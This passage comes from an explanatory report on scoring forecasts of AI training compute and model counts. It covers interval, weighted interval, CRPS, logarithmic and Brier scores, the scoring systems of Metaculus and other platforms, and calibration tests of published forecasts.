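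The logarithmic score doesn't work here, because zero has no logarithm. A common remedy is to add 1 to the bounds and the outcome before taking logarithms. The score is still proper, because this transformation is also increasing, and scores for larger counts hardly change. Kumar and Manning's score for an outcome of 45 would change from 1.97 to 1.91. For a range of 0 to 0 and an outcome of 1, the score would be 20 × log(2/1), or 6.0.

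Adding 0.5 instead would raise that last score to 9.5, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary constant when values are near zero. A scorer who expects many zeros could use the linear score for those questions and report them separately.

### Averaging over questions with different units

A forecaster's record usually covers several quantities, and a linear score depends on their units. Suppose someone predicts 40 to 60 million H100e for the world's chip stock and 12 to 38 for the number of large models. If the scorer counts chips in millions, the widths are 20 and 26, and both affect the average score. If the scorer counts individual chips, the first width is 20 million, and the model count has almost no effect on the average. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the chip range has a width of 0.18 in either unit.

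The problem also arises when forecasts use the same unit. Kumar and Manning's 90% ranges for the end of 2026 are 51 to 119 models above 10^25 FLOP and 12 to 38 above 10^26. If each outcome were 10% above its upper bound, the linear penalties would be 238 and 76, so the miss at the 10^25 threshold would count about three times as much. The logarithmic penalty would be 0.83 for both.

Benchmark scores need a different scale because they can't exceed 100%. One option is the base-10 logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% range of 80% to 90%. Outcomes of 75% and 95% both miss by five percentage points, and both score 110 on the linear scale. On the log-odds scale they score 2.9 and 6.8, because going from 90% to 95% halves the number of unsolved problems, while going from 75% to 80% reduces it by only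 a fifth.

A scorer could also divide each score by a fixed number, such as the width of a reference range chosen in advance, without changing which answer has the best expected score. Dividing by the outcome to get a percentage error does change it. Low outcomes get more weight, so forecasters would do better by shifting their ranges down.

Skill scores have a similar flaw. They compare a forecaster with a simple reference method, giving 0 for matching the reference and 1 for a perfect forecast. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. With one common skill score for yes-or-no forecasts, forecasters gain almost nothing by misreporting once they have made many independent forecasts, but most AI forecasters have answered only a few related questions.

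Changing the scale does not make hard and easy questions equivalent. A range for next year can be much narrower than one for 2030, so someone who answers only short-term questions will tend to get lower scores. Gneiting and Raftery consider scores directly comparable only if the forecasters answered exactly the same questions.

### Unlimited penalties and Greenberg's alternative

The interval score has no upper limit. Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions with 90% ranges that each have a logarithmic width of 0.5, roughly a factor of three. Nine ranges contain the outcome, but the tenth outcome is ten times the upper bound, so that range scores 20.5 and the average is 2.5. Another forecaster whose ranges all spanned a factor of 100 and contained the outcome would average 2.0, which is better because lower scores are better.

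Such a harsh penalty is arguably justified, because the forecaster gave an outcome above the upper bound only a 5% chance, and an agency that relied on the forecast could have been badly unprepared. But it also means that one surprise decides the comparison and the other nine questions hardly matter.

If the penalty were capped, forecasters would score best by reporting a lower upper bound than they believed. For example, if the penalty stopped growing 5 models beyond the upper bound, raising the bound slightly would not reduce the penalty when the outcome was further away than that. Forecasters could then ignore the chance of an investment boom that produced hundreds of models.

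Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, argues that giving up properness can be worthwhile when the aim is to teach people. He developed his rules for Calibrate Your Judgment, an app made with the funder Open Philanthropy. Its users practise on thousands of questions and see a score after each one, so they need to understand quickly whether they did well.

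He found that the usual scores for ranges confused users. Users couldn't reliably tell from gaining or losing points whether their range contained the answer. An answer at the edge of the range earned as much as one in the middle. Users who gave an enormous range to admit that they knew nothing lost an enormous number of points.

No proper score can reward a forecaster for the answer being near the middle of the range. Brehmer and Gneiting note that essentially all proper scores for these ranges have the same general form, in which the score when the answer falls inside the range depends only on the bounds, apart from a possible bonus that is the same for every forecaster.

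Greenberg therefore gave up properness in his two rules for ranges, "Distance" and "Order of magnitude". He wanted a hit to earn points, with more for a narrow range and for an answer near the middle, and a miss to lose points. An answer at the edge of the range should earn about zero, and gains and losses should be limited.

For example, under a simplified rule, a forecast whose range contains the outcome earns 10 × (4ab/w²) × 100/(100 + w) points, where w is the width of the range and a and b are the distances from the outcome to the two bounds. A forecast that misses loses 0.2 points for each model between the outcome and the nearer bound, up to 50 points.

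| Outcome | Points for 12 to 38 | Points for 18 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| 37 | 1.2 | −1.4 |
| 45 | −1.4 | −3.0 |

These points are easier to interpret than scores of 26 and 166, but an honest range no longer earns the most points on average. If a forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 models, their honest 90% range is about 26 models wide and earns an average of 5.4 points. A range 43 models wide, with a 99% chance of containing the outcome, earns an average of 6.0. This flaw may do little harm in a practice app, where the user has no reason to exploit the rule, but the interval score is safer for a public ranking or a prize.

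As a rule of thumb, Greenberg recommends scoring on a linear scale when the possible answers are of similar size, such as the year of an event in the twentieth century. He recommends a logarithmic scale when answers must be positive and can span many orders of magnitude, such as the number of trees in the United States.

### When forecasters state a probability but not the quantiles

A 90% range could leave 5% of the probability on each side, or 1% below and 9% above. The interval score assumes an equal split. Two forecasters might give long series of 90% ranges without saying how they divided the remaining 10%. Askanazi and colleagues conclude that the problem of scoring them is "difficult, and perhaps unsolvable".

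Many forecasters would naturally give the shortest range that contains 90% of their probability. This is the same as the equal-tailed range for a symmetric bell curve, but not for a lopsided distribution. If the lowest outcomes are the most likely and probability falls steadily as values rise, the shortest range starts at the lowest possible value, and the remaining 10% all lies above the range.

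Askanazi and colleagues construct an example of this kind with 75% ranges for a quantity between 0 and 1:

| | Width | Chance of containing the outcome | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest 75% range | 0.13 | 75% | 0.29 |
| Equal-tailed range with both bounds set too high | 0.19 | 70% | 0.26 |

The second range is wider and contains the outcome less than 75% of the time, yet it has the better expected score. Its bounds are closer to the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles, which give the best expected interval score. A forecaster asked only for a 75% range might give the first one, because that request doesn't specify which quantiles to use.

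The authors looked for a score that would favour the shortest range with the right coverage without requiring the scorer to know the true probabilities. All the popular candidates they examined failed. Some could be tuned to work for a particular distribution, but only if the scorer knew that distribution. The authors suggest that forecasters give full distributions instead.

Brehmer and Gneiting later proved that no strictly proper score for the shortest range exists in many practical settings. One of their examples shows why. Suppose a forecaster has two theories:

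- Under the first, 90% of the probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% range is 0 to 1.
- Under the second, 90% is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the rest between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% range is 0 to 2.

If the forecaster is 99% sure of the first theory, the range from 0 to 1 contains 89.55% of the probability, which is slightly too little. So little probability lies between 1 and 2 that the range has to extend all the way to 2. The same happens if the second theory has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

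For a forecaster who is certain of the first theory, a strictly proper score would have to give 0 to 1 a better expected score than 0 to 2. Expected scores change gradually as beliefs change, so 0 to 1 would still have the better expected score if the forecaster gave the second theory a small enough chance, even though the correct answer would then be 0 to 2.

The objection is right about shortest ranges, but a scorer can avoid it by asking for specific quantiles. The question should be "Give a number with a 5% chance that the outcome is lower, and another with a 5% chance that it is higher" instead of "Give a 90% range." All forecasters are then estimating the same two quantiles, and the interval score is proper for them. Brehmer and Gneiting say their results support using the interval score in forecasting competitions such as M5 and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub.

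Equal-tailed ranges also stay equal-tailed when the scale changes. The 5% and 95% quantiles of a model count become the 5% and 95% quantiles of its logarithm, but the shortest 90% range for the count may not be the shortest on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters aiming for the shortest range would therefore need to know which scale the scorer would use.

A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows another danger of focusing on width. They generated 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods for a quantity that was much harder to predict at some times than at others. All three methods' 95% ranges contained the outcome about 95% of the time.

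| Method | Average width | Average interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles based on current conditions | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same range every time | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third method had the narrowest ranges on average, partly because it shrank them to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. A scorer who looked only at the hit rate and the average width would have preferred it. The interval score also counts how far outside the range each missed outcome fell, which put the first method ahead.

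The question can't be changed once a forecast is public. Kumar and Manning took their bounds from the 5% and 95% quantiles of their simulations, so the interval score applies. If a forecaster gave only a range and a probability, the scorer has to assume equal tails and should state that assumption.

### Why a scenario range can't have an interval score

Epoch AI states no probability for its scenario range of about 10 to 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, so α is undefined and the scorer can't calculate the penalty for a miss. The table shows the score for an outcome of 100 models, 20 above the upper end of the range, under different assumptions.

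| Assumed probability of 10 to 80 | Multiplier | Score for an outcome of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 150 |
| 80% | 10 | 270 |
| 90% | 20 | 470 |
| 98% | 100 | 2,070 |

The highest score is almost 14 times the lowest, and the only difference is a probability that the scorer made up.

If the outcome is between 10 and 80, the formula gives Epoch AI's range a score of 70, whatever probability we assume for the range. Comparing that with Kumar and Manning's 26 is fair only if both ranges have the same probability. If Epoch AI thought the outcome had a 98% chance of being in its range, we would need Kumar and Manning's 98% range, which would be wider than 12 to 38. Epoch AI also chose its outer scenarios to show what would happen under extreme assumptions, and narrowing them to improve a score would defeat that purpose.

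A scorer could use a multiplier of 10 for the 80% interval within a single scenario, but only if investment and the number of new models turned out roughly as that scenario assumed. Otherwise, a miss might just mean that the scenario didn't happen.

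## Scoring quantiles, full distributions and yes-or-no questions

Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% range of 12 to 38 for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, but the first has a median of 15 and the second a median of 24. If the outcome is 24, both get an interval score of 26, even though the second forecaster's median was exactly right. A scorer needs more than the two bounds to tell the forecasts apart.

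### The weighted interval score

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the median with one or more ranges. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it for a median m, an outcome y and K ranges:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × IS over all ranges] / (K + ½)

IS is a range's interval score, and 1 − α is the range's stated probability. Lower scores are better. The quantiles of 12, 24 and 38 from Kumar and Manning give one range with α = 0.1, so the interval score gets a weight of 0.05:

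| | Outcome of 24 | Outcome of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance from the median | 0 | 10.5 |
| 0.05 × interval score | 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 | 0.05 × 166 = 8.3 |
| Sum divided by 1.5 | 0.87 | 12.5 |

With an outcome of 24, the forecaster whose median was 15 scores 3.9 instead of 0.87.

A scorer can get the same numbers by averaging a penalty for each quantile. For a quantile with a share τ of the probability below it, the penalty is 2τ times the distance to the outcome if the outcome is higher, and 2(1 − τ) times the distance if it is lower. With an outcome of 45, the penalties for the quantiles 12, 24 and 38 are 3.3, 21 and 13.3, and their average is 12.5. The median's penalty makes up more than half of the total.

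Like the interval score, the WIS stays the same if every quantile and the outcome shift by the same amount. If a forecaster knows that 7 models were out by the end of 2025, a range of 12 to 38 for the end of 2026 means 5 to 31 new models, and the forecasts of the total and of new models get the same score. The scores are sure to match only if the forecasts are scored on a linear scale and the 2025 count is already known.

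### The continuous ranked probability score

As the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which uses the full distribution. For each possible value, the scorer takes the forecast probability that the outcome will be that value or lower, then subtracts 1 if the outcome was that low and 0 if it wasn't. The CRPS is the sum of the squared differences, or their integral for quantities that aren't whole numbers.

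Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% to 0, 1, 2 and 3 models above some very high threshold:

| Number of models | Probability of that many or fewer | Squared gap if the outcome is 2 | Squared gap if the outcome is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 0.33 | 2.93 |

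The CRPS measures how far the forecaster's probability was from the outcome, in the units of the forecast. If someone put all their probability on 2 models, their score would be the distance between 2 and the outcome, so they would score 0 for an outcome of 2 and 3 for an outcome of 5.

Three quantiles give only a rough approximation. The table shows the scores for a bell curve centred on 24 models with a standard deviation of 8.

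| Information used | Score for an outcome of 24 | Score for an outcome of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 quantiles (5%, 50%, 95%) | 0.88 | 13.1 |
| 23 quantiles | 1.7 | 15.0 |
| Full distribution (CRPS) | 1.9 | 16.5 |

The forecast is the same in every row, so a scorer can't compare one forecaster's three-quantile score with another's 23-quantile score.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions, asked its contributors to report these 23 quantiles, which give a median and 11 ranges from 10% to 98%. The quantiles are slightly closer together in the tails, so the WIS gives the tails a little more weight than the CRPS does. Bracher and colleagues compared average scores for 26 models in a US flu-forecasting competition and found that the WIS and CRPS agreed almost perfectly. Epidemic forecasters still use the WIS widely. *EpiFlow* (2026) describes it as their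 "de facto standard", and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same 11 ranges.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For a continuous quantity, it uses the probability density at the outcome, which is the probability per unit there. Higher scores are better. The score doesn't depend on how the forecaster divided the rest of the probability, so putting more of it on values near the outcome doesn't raise the score.

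The logarithmic score and the CRPS can therefore rank two forecasters in opposite orders. Suppose the outcome is 45 models, and both forecasters gave bell curves:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 36 | 22 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 10 |
| Probability of about 45 models | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 350 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −11.7 | −5.9 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 7.9 | 17.4 |

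A's central estimate was much closer to the outcome than B's, but A gave that outcome almost no probability, while B allowed for it. An agency that hired staff for A's 36 models would have been better prepared than one that hired for B's 22, so A's forecast was more useful for that decision, but an insurer that relied on A's probabilities could have gone bankrupt.

Bracher and colleagues make a similar argument about hospital beds. They prefer scores that account for distance when outcomes are hard to predict, but accept that the logarithmic score may suit cases where a single badly wrong forecast is very harmful. In the flu competition, two models with fairly accurate centres but overly thin tails got good ranked scores and exceptionally poor logarithmic ones. The competition cut off logarithmic scores at −10, which makes the score improper.

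A scorer can't calculate a logarithmic score from quantiles alone. Kumar and Manning put at most 5% of the probability above 38 models. If we spread 5% evenly over the counts from 39 to 45, an outcome of 45 gets a logarithmic score of −4.9. If we spread it evenly from 39 to 200, the same outcome scores −8.1. Their WIS is 12.5 in both cases, because it depends only on the outcome and the quantiles they published.

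### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance that more than 38 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP scores 0.0025 if the answer is no and 0.9025 if it is yes. If they believe the chance is 5%, their expected score is 0.0475. Reporting either 0% or 10% would worsen it to 0.05.

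Each squared gap in the CRPS is also the Brier score for a yes-or-no question. Each row of the table for 0 to 4 models represents one question, such as whether there will be at most one model, and the CRPS is the sum of the Brier scores for all the rows.

Squared probabilities are hard to interpret, so *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) proposes the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Perfect foresight gets 100%, and always answering 50% gets 50%. The square root has to come after averaging over all questions, because for a single question it gives the distance between the probability and the outcome, which is not a proper score.

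The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for very confident forecasts. If someone says 99% and the answer is no, the Brier score is 0.980 and the logarithmic score is −4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier score is hardly any worse, at 0.998, but the logarithmic score falls to −6.9. Metaculus chose logarithmic scores for this reason, since it wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences.

### How Metaculus scores a numeric question

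Whoever writes a numeric question on Metaculus sets a lower and an upper bound. Forecasters draw a density between the bounds and can put some of their probability outside them. If the outcome is inside the bounds, the score depends on the logarithm of the density at that value. If the outcome is beyond one of the bounds, the site scores the forecast like a yes-or-no question about whether that would happen, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*.

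Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022) asks about the largest training runs by various years. For one of these years, the crowd's quartiles were 1.3 × 10^25, 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and it put 8.5% of its probability above the upper bound of 10^26. If the outcome were above that bound, the crowd's logarithmic score would be the logarithm of 0.085, or −2.5, whether the largest run took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP or 5 × 10^26. A forecaster who expected a much larger run than everyone else would get no credit for being right about its size.

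Metaculus converts logarithmic scores into baseline scores and peer scores. The baseline score compares a forecast with a flat one, which treats all values between the bounds as equally likely. The peer score compares it with the other forecasts on the same question. The site's published score limits for numeric questions are consistent with a multiplier of 50. For example, Metaculus adds a flat layer to every forecast's density, so the density is never less than 1% of a flat forecast's. The worst possible baseline score is −230, which is about 50 times the natural logarithm of 0.01.

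The table shows how this works for three forecasters at a single moment.

| | Density at the outcome (flat forecast = 1) | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 4 | 69 | 52 |
| Forecaster 2 | 2 | 35 | 0 |
| Forecaster 3 | 1 | 0 | −52 |

Each peer score is 50 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the other forecasters' scores, so the peer scores on a question add up to zero. Forecaster 2 did better than the flat forecast but no better than the average of the other two.

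The two scores can differ widely on the same question. In Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the crowd's quartiles for one year were $60 million, $128 million and $214 million, with 0.2% of the probability above the upper bound of $1 billion. The outcome was $178 million. The crowd got a baseline score of 18.0 and a peer score of 65.4. Subtracting the peer score from the baseline score suggests that the other forecasts had an average baseline score of about −47. A few very narrow forecasts that missed could pull the average down that far.

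A baseline score of 18.0 also seems low for an outcome between the median and the upper quartile. The crowd put 25% of its probability on the $86 million range between those two points, or about 0.29% per million dollars. If the question had a linear scale from zero to $1 billion, a flat forecast would put 0.1% on each million, and the crowd's score would be about 53. Part of the difference may be that Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, so the crowd's earlier forecasts count too.

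Each forecast is weighted by how long it stands. Time before a forecaster's first prediction scores zero, so forecasters who can score above zero benefit from starting early. Some tournaments instead use "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at one specified time.

Averaging scores over time can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs when a question can end early. Suppose a question asks whether a developer will release a model within ten months, and a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of a release at the end of the first month and no chance of one later. If a site averages only over the months before the release, the first month makes up the whole score if the answer is yes, but only a tenth of it if the answer is no. The forecaster would do best by saying 91% in the first month and 0% afterward. Metaculus avoids this by scoring the nine months after a release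 as zero, which gives the first month the same weight in both cases and makes 50% the best answer for that month.

Prizes bring back some of the problem. Metaculus divides a tournament's prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, and forecasters with negative totals get nothing. Metaculus considers this "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Questions about AI compute are often closely related, so Metaculus can give them less weight.

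### Threshold questions on training compute

Some platforms ask about a single threshold instead of a whole distribution. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked whether anyone would train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, with separate answers for US and non-US developers. In December 2025, the crowd's probabilities were 81% for US developers and 55% for non-US developers, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. If only US developers reached the threshold, the Brier scores would be 0.036 and 0.30, respectively.

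The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since ended and shut down its platform, with 298 of its 409 questions scored. It ranked forecasters by relative Brier score. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a score with the same name, which compares a forecaster's Brier score each day with the median for all forecasters that day. RAND's question would have excluded forecasts made after the qualifying model's publication date. Forecasters may have had the same reason to overstate early probabilities as in the ten-month example, depending on how the platform averaged the remaining days.

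A single threshold reveals little about the rest of the distribution. An 81% chance of passing 10^27 FLOP could go with a median of 1.5 × 10^27 or 10^28. Several thresholds on the same quantity show much more. Suppose a forecaster answers four questions about the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026:

| Question | Probability of yes | Brier score if the outcome is 24 |
|---|---|---|
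| More than 10 models? | 97% | 0.001 |
| More than 20? | 65% | 0.123 |
| More than 30? | 28% | 0.078 |
| More than 40? | 8% | 0.006 |

Subtracting neighbouring answers gives the probability of each group of counts, such as 37% for 21 to 30 models. The four Brier scores add up to 0.21. Multiplying that sum by the 10-model gap between thresholds gives a rough estimate of the CRPS, about 2 models. But all four questions are about one outcome, so a scorer who treats them as independent tests will overestimate the evidence.

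A forecaster's answers can also contradict each other. If this forecaster published a 90% range of 12 to 38, they would be giving at most a 5% chance to more than 38 models. That would contradict the 8% chance they gave to more than 40, since every count above 40 is also above 38. Likewise, nobody can consistently accept Kumar and Manning's range and give a one-in-ten chance to the 80 models in Epoch AI's aggressive scenario. When answers conflict, a scorer can't tell which one the forecaster believes and should score the answers separately.

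A similar check shows whether two forecasters disagree, though disagreement doesn't make either of them incoherent. Kumar and Manning's quantiles for the number of models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 are 0, 2 and 5, which puts the chance of at least one such model above 50% and at most 95%. RAND's crowd put the chance for US developers alone at 81%, so the chance for any developer must be at least that high. If US and non-US results were independent, with a 45% chance of no non-US model, it would be 1 − 0.19 × 0.45, or 91%, which is within Kumar and Manning's range.

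These answers are compatible, especially since RAND's question allowed five more months. RAND would also have voided its question if new information showed that a model published before the question opened had used 10^27 FLOP, and Kumar and Manning's count has no such rule.

Other platforms divide the possible values into bins. These have to cover every outcome, but it's easy to leave a gap. One copy of a Manifold market on training compute has no bin for values between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If a quantile falls in an open-ended bin, its exact value is unknown. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's market for the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026 put 8% on a score of 185 or more, so the 95% quantile was somewhere above 185.

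Bins also need a score that takes their order into account. In Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025), forecasters divide their probability among six bins, from below 3,000 megawatts to 6,000 or more, for the power capacity of the largest data centre planned in the US by the end of 2030. Suppose the outcome is in the fourth bin, and one forecaster was certain of the fifth while another was certain of the first. As scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* points out, the ordinary Brier score treats each bin separately, so its sum over all six bins is 2 for both forecasters.

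Good Judgment Open scores ordered answers with an "ordered categorical scoring rule". The usual approach is to turn the six bins into five yes-or-no questions, one for each boundary, and average the Brier scores. The forecaster who chose the fifth bin is wrong about one boundary and scores 0.2, while the one who chose the first bin is wrong about three and scores 0.6.

### Surveys that collect a few quantiles

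Expert surveys usually ask for only a few quantiles, because drawing full distributions for dozens of questions would take too long. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked for quantiles on questions such as how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* uses the medians of the participants' 5% and 95% answers to work out a range of growth rates.

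A scorer can apply the WIS to any such survey by averaging the penalties for whichever quantiles it collected. For example, if an expert had given the same quartiles as the Metaculus crowd on training costs, the penalties for an outcome of $178 million would be:

- 25% quantile, $60 million: 0.5 × 118 = 59
- Median, $128 million: 1 × 50 = 50
- 75% quantile, $214 million: 0.5 × 36 = 18

The average is about $42 million. This works equally well for panels that ask only for quartiles, but the score then doesn't measure the tails. Two experts could give the same quartiles, and get the same score, even if one thought there was a 20% chance of a training run above $1 billion and the other thought there was almost no chance.

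The scorer also has to decide whether to score each expert or the panel as a whole. The WIS of the experts' averaged quantiles can't be worse than the average of their individual scores. If two experts have medians of 20 and 40 models and the outcome is 30, each is off by 10, but the average of their medians is exactly right. A panel's score is therefore a poor guide to how well a typical member did. Panels often publish the median of the experts' answers instead of the mean, and the median can score worse than the experts do on average.

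Some survey answers that look like probabilities are forecasts of a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI, known as LEAP, asked what percentage of its members would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. Someone who answers 60% for slow progress might be certain that most members will choose it. Scoring that answer as a 60% probability of slow progress would penalize them for uncertainty they didn't express. To score it fairly, the answer should be compared with the percentage of members who actually choose slow progress. Squared error is suitable when an expert gives one number for each scenario, because the best answer is then the average percentage they expect, and the three averages add up to 100%.

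## Whether ranges contain the outcome as often as they claim

If a forecaster publishes many 90% ranges, about 90% of the outcomes should fall inside them. Statisticians call the share of outcomes inside the ranges "coverage", and the ranges are calibrated when coverage matches the stated probability. When the bounds are the 5% and 95% quantiles, about 5% of outcomes should also fall below the range and about 5% above it. If all the misses were above the range, the forecaster would be underestimating growth, even with coverage of exactly 90%.

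Ranges can contain the outcome exactly as often as they should and still not be useful. A forecaster could reach 90% coverage by answering nine questions out of ten with a range of zero to one million models, and the tenth with a range of one million to two million, which is sure to miss.

### Calibration and sharpness

Sharpness is how narrow the ranges are, and unlike calibration, it doesn't depend on the outcomes. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a method sharp if its ranges are narrower on average than those of a naive method, such as one that uses only historical averages. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, sum up the goal as "the sharper the better, subject to calibration", meaning that among forecasters with the right coverage, the best has the narrowest ranges.

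*Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) compares several kinds of forecaster on 1,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, whose centre changed at random from case to case. The table shows three of the forecasters, all of which gave 90% ranges.

| Forecaster | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score (lower is better) |
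|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the centre each time | 88% | 3.29 | 4.23 |
| Gives the same range every time | 91% | 4.65 | 5.92 |
| Always puts the centre 1 too high or 1 too low | 73% | 3.29 | 6.55 |

The forecaster who always gives the same range is calibrated, but that range doesn't help tell a high outcome from a low one. The forecaster who misplaces the centre gives ranges as narrow as the best forecaster's but is overconfident, missing 27% of outcomes instead of 10%. Ranking by coverage alone would put the constant range first, because the best forecaster's coverage happened to be 88%, but the best forecaster ranks first on the interval score.

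### People's ranges are usually too narrow

People who choose ranges by judgement tend to be overconfident. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, a paper from 1969, Alpert and Raiffa (2013) studied how well untrained people estimate quantities they don't know. Participants gave 25% and 75% quantiles, so half of the true values should have fallen between them. According to the passage quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), twice as many fell outside as inside, so the 50% ranges contained only about 33% of the true values.

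If errors follow a bell curve, ranges with that coverage are too narrow by a factor of about 1.6. With the same error in width, 90% ranges would contain the outcome about 71% of the time, and 98% ranges about 86% of the time. The participants' 98% ranges did much worse than that, missing around 40% of true values when they should have missed only 2%.

The results varied a lot between questions and between people, so telling everyone to widen their ranges is not enough. A correction that suited the average participant would have made some people's ranges too wide and left others' too narrow.

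Experience with feedback seems to help. According to the 1981 review *Calibration of Probabilities*, weather forecasters, who typically have several years of practice in judging probabilities, are quite well calibrated. In US Weather Bureau data from 1967 and 1968, the stated chances of rain in the next forecast period differed from the observed frequencies by only about 3 percentage points on average.

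In a 1974 study by Murphy and Winkler, two weather forecasters stated the chance that the next day's high temperature would fall within a range of 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit, centred on their median. The chances they gave were consistently too high.

A weather forecaster learns the outcome the next day, but someone who forecasts the number of AI models for 2028 waits years for one outcome and may then have to argue about how to count the models.

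### A test on the years used to build the forecast

Kumar and Manning tested their model-count simulation by running it for 2020 to 2023 and comparing the results with the counts in Epoch AI's data. The table shows each actual count, followed by the simulation's 90% range.

| Models counted | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP | 2 (0 to 4) | 9 (8 to 27) | 29 (19 to 60) | 54 (36 to 128) |
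| Above 10^24 FLOP | 0 (0 to 0) | 3 (0 to 3) | 8 (3 to 10) | 19 (13 to 44) |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 0 (0 to 0) | 0 (0 to 0) | 0 (0 to 0) | 4 (0 to 5) |
| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude of the largest | 3 (1 to 12) | 4 (1 to 19) | 5 (1 to 12) | 5 (2 to 18) |
| Within 1 order of magnitude | 7 (5 to 24) | 19 (5 to 34) | 16 (4 to 28) | 11 (5 to 35) |
| Within 1.5 orders of magnitude | 11 (8 to 39) | 27 (8 to 51) | 22 (7 to 44) | 17 (9 to 50) |

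All 24 counts are inside their ranges. Kumar and Manning call this "considerable evidence" that their ranges for future years will contain the outcomes too.

But a calibrated forecaster would expect 2.4 misses from 24 ranges at 90% confidence. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of no misses would be 0.9^24, or about 8%, whereas ranges with a true coverage of 98% would have a 62% chance of no misses. Taken at face value, the perfect record is therefore a sign that the ranges were too wide.

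Four of the 24 cells are also no test of the ranges, because the range is 0 to 0 and the count is zero. These cells cover models above 10^24 FLOP in 2020 and models above 10^25 FLOP in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Excluding them leaves 20 cells and raises the chance of no misses to 12%.

The remaining counts overlap heavily. The first three rows are cumulative, so the 54 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023 include the 29 from the year before. A model above 10^25 FLOP is also above 10^24 and 10^23, and the 27 models within 1.5 orders of magnitude of the largest in 2021 include the 19 within one order of magnitude. If one of the simulated counts is right, the others probably will be too.

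A more serious problem is that Kumar and Manning chose the simulation's settings using data from 2017 to 2023, which includes all four test years. For example, they let the largest model's share of training compute go up to 50% to accommodate OpenAI's GPT-3, which had about 46% in 2020, and then tested whether the simulation could reproduce 2020. The test shows that the settings fit the past, but a forecaster in 2019 wouldn't have had them.

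The medians also look more accurate than one would expect from real forecasts. Six of the 20 informative counts equal the simulated median exactly, including the 29 and the 54 in the top row. Some exact matches are likely for small counts, but a forecaster who hadn't seen the data would need considerable luck to match both 29 and 54. Other counts, such as the 9 models in 2021, are closer to a bound than to the median.

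The version they tested differs slightly from the one behind their forecasts. In the test, they assumed that the largest model's share was equally likely to be any value between 5% and 50%. For 2025 to 2028, they made low shares more likely because they expected more developers to train very large models. This change raises the median number of models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 from 68 to 81, and the test provides no evidence for that increase.

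The year 2024 is a slightly better check because the forecasters didn't use it to fit the main trends. Their simulation gave a range of 18 to 27 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year, and Epoch AI counted 24. But they had set the size of 2024's largest model to match GPT-4o, so this range was also based partly on known data from the year being forecast.

Kumar and Manning acknowledge that they often had only six data points to set the width of their ranges. The 24 cells come from the same short history, so they can't provide much more information than those six points.

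### A test on years left out of the data

Epoch AI tested its projection on a year outside the data used to fit it. It predicted the number of new models in 2024 from data up to 2022, and again from data up to 2019. Across four compute thresholds, the two-year predictions were off by 5 models on average and the five-year predictions by 8.5. The 2019 cut-off is an especially hard test because the data end before GPT-3 and the rise of large language models.

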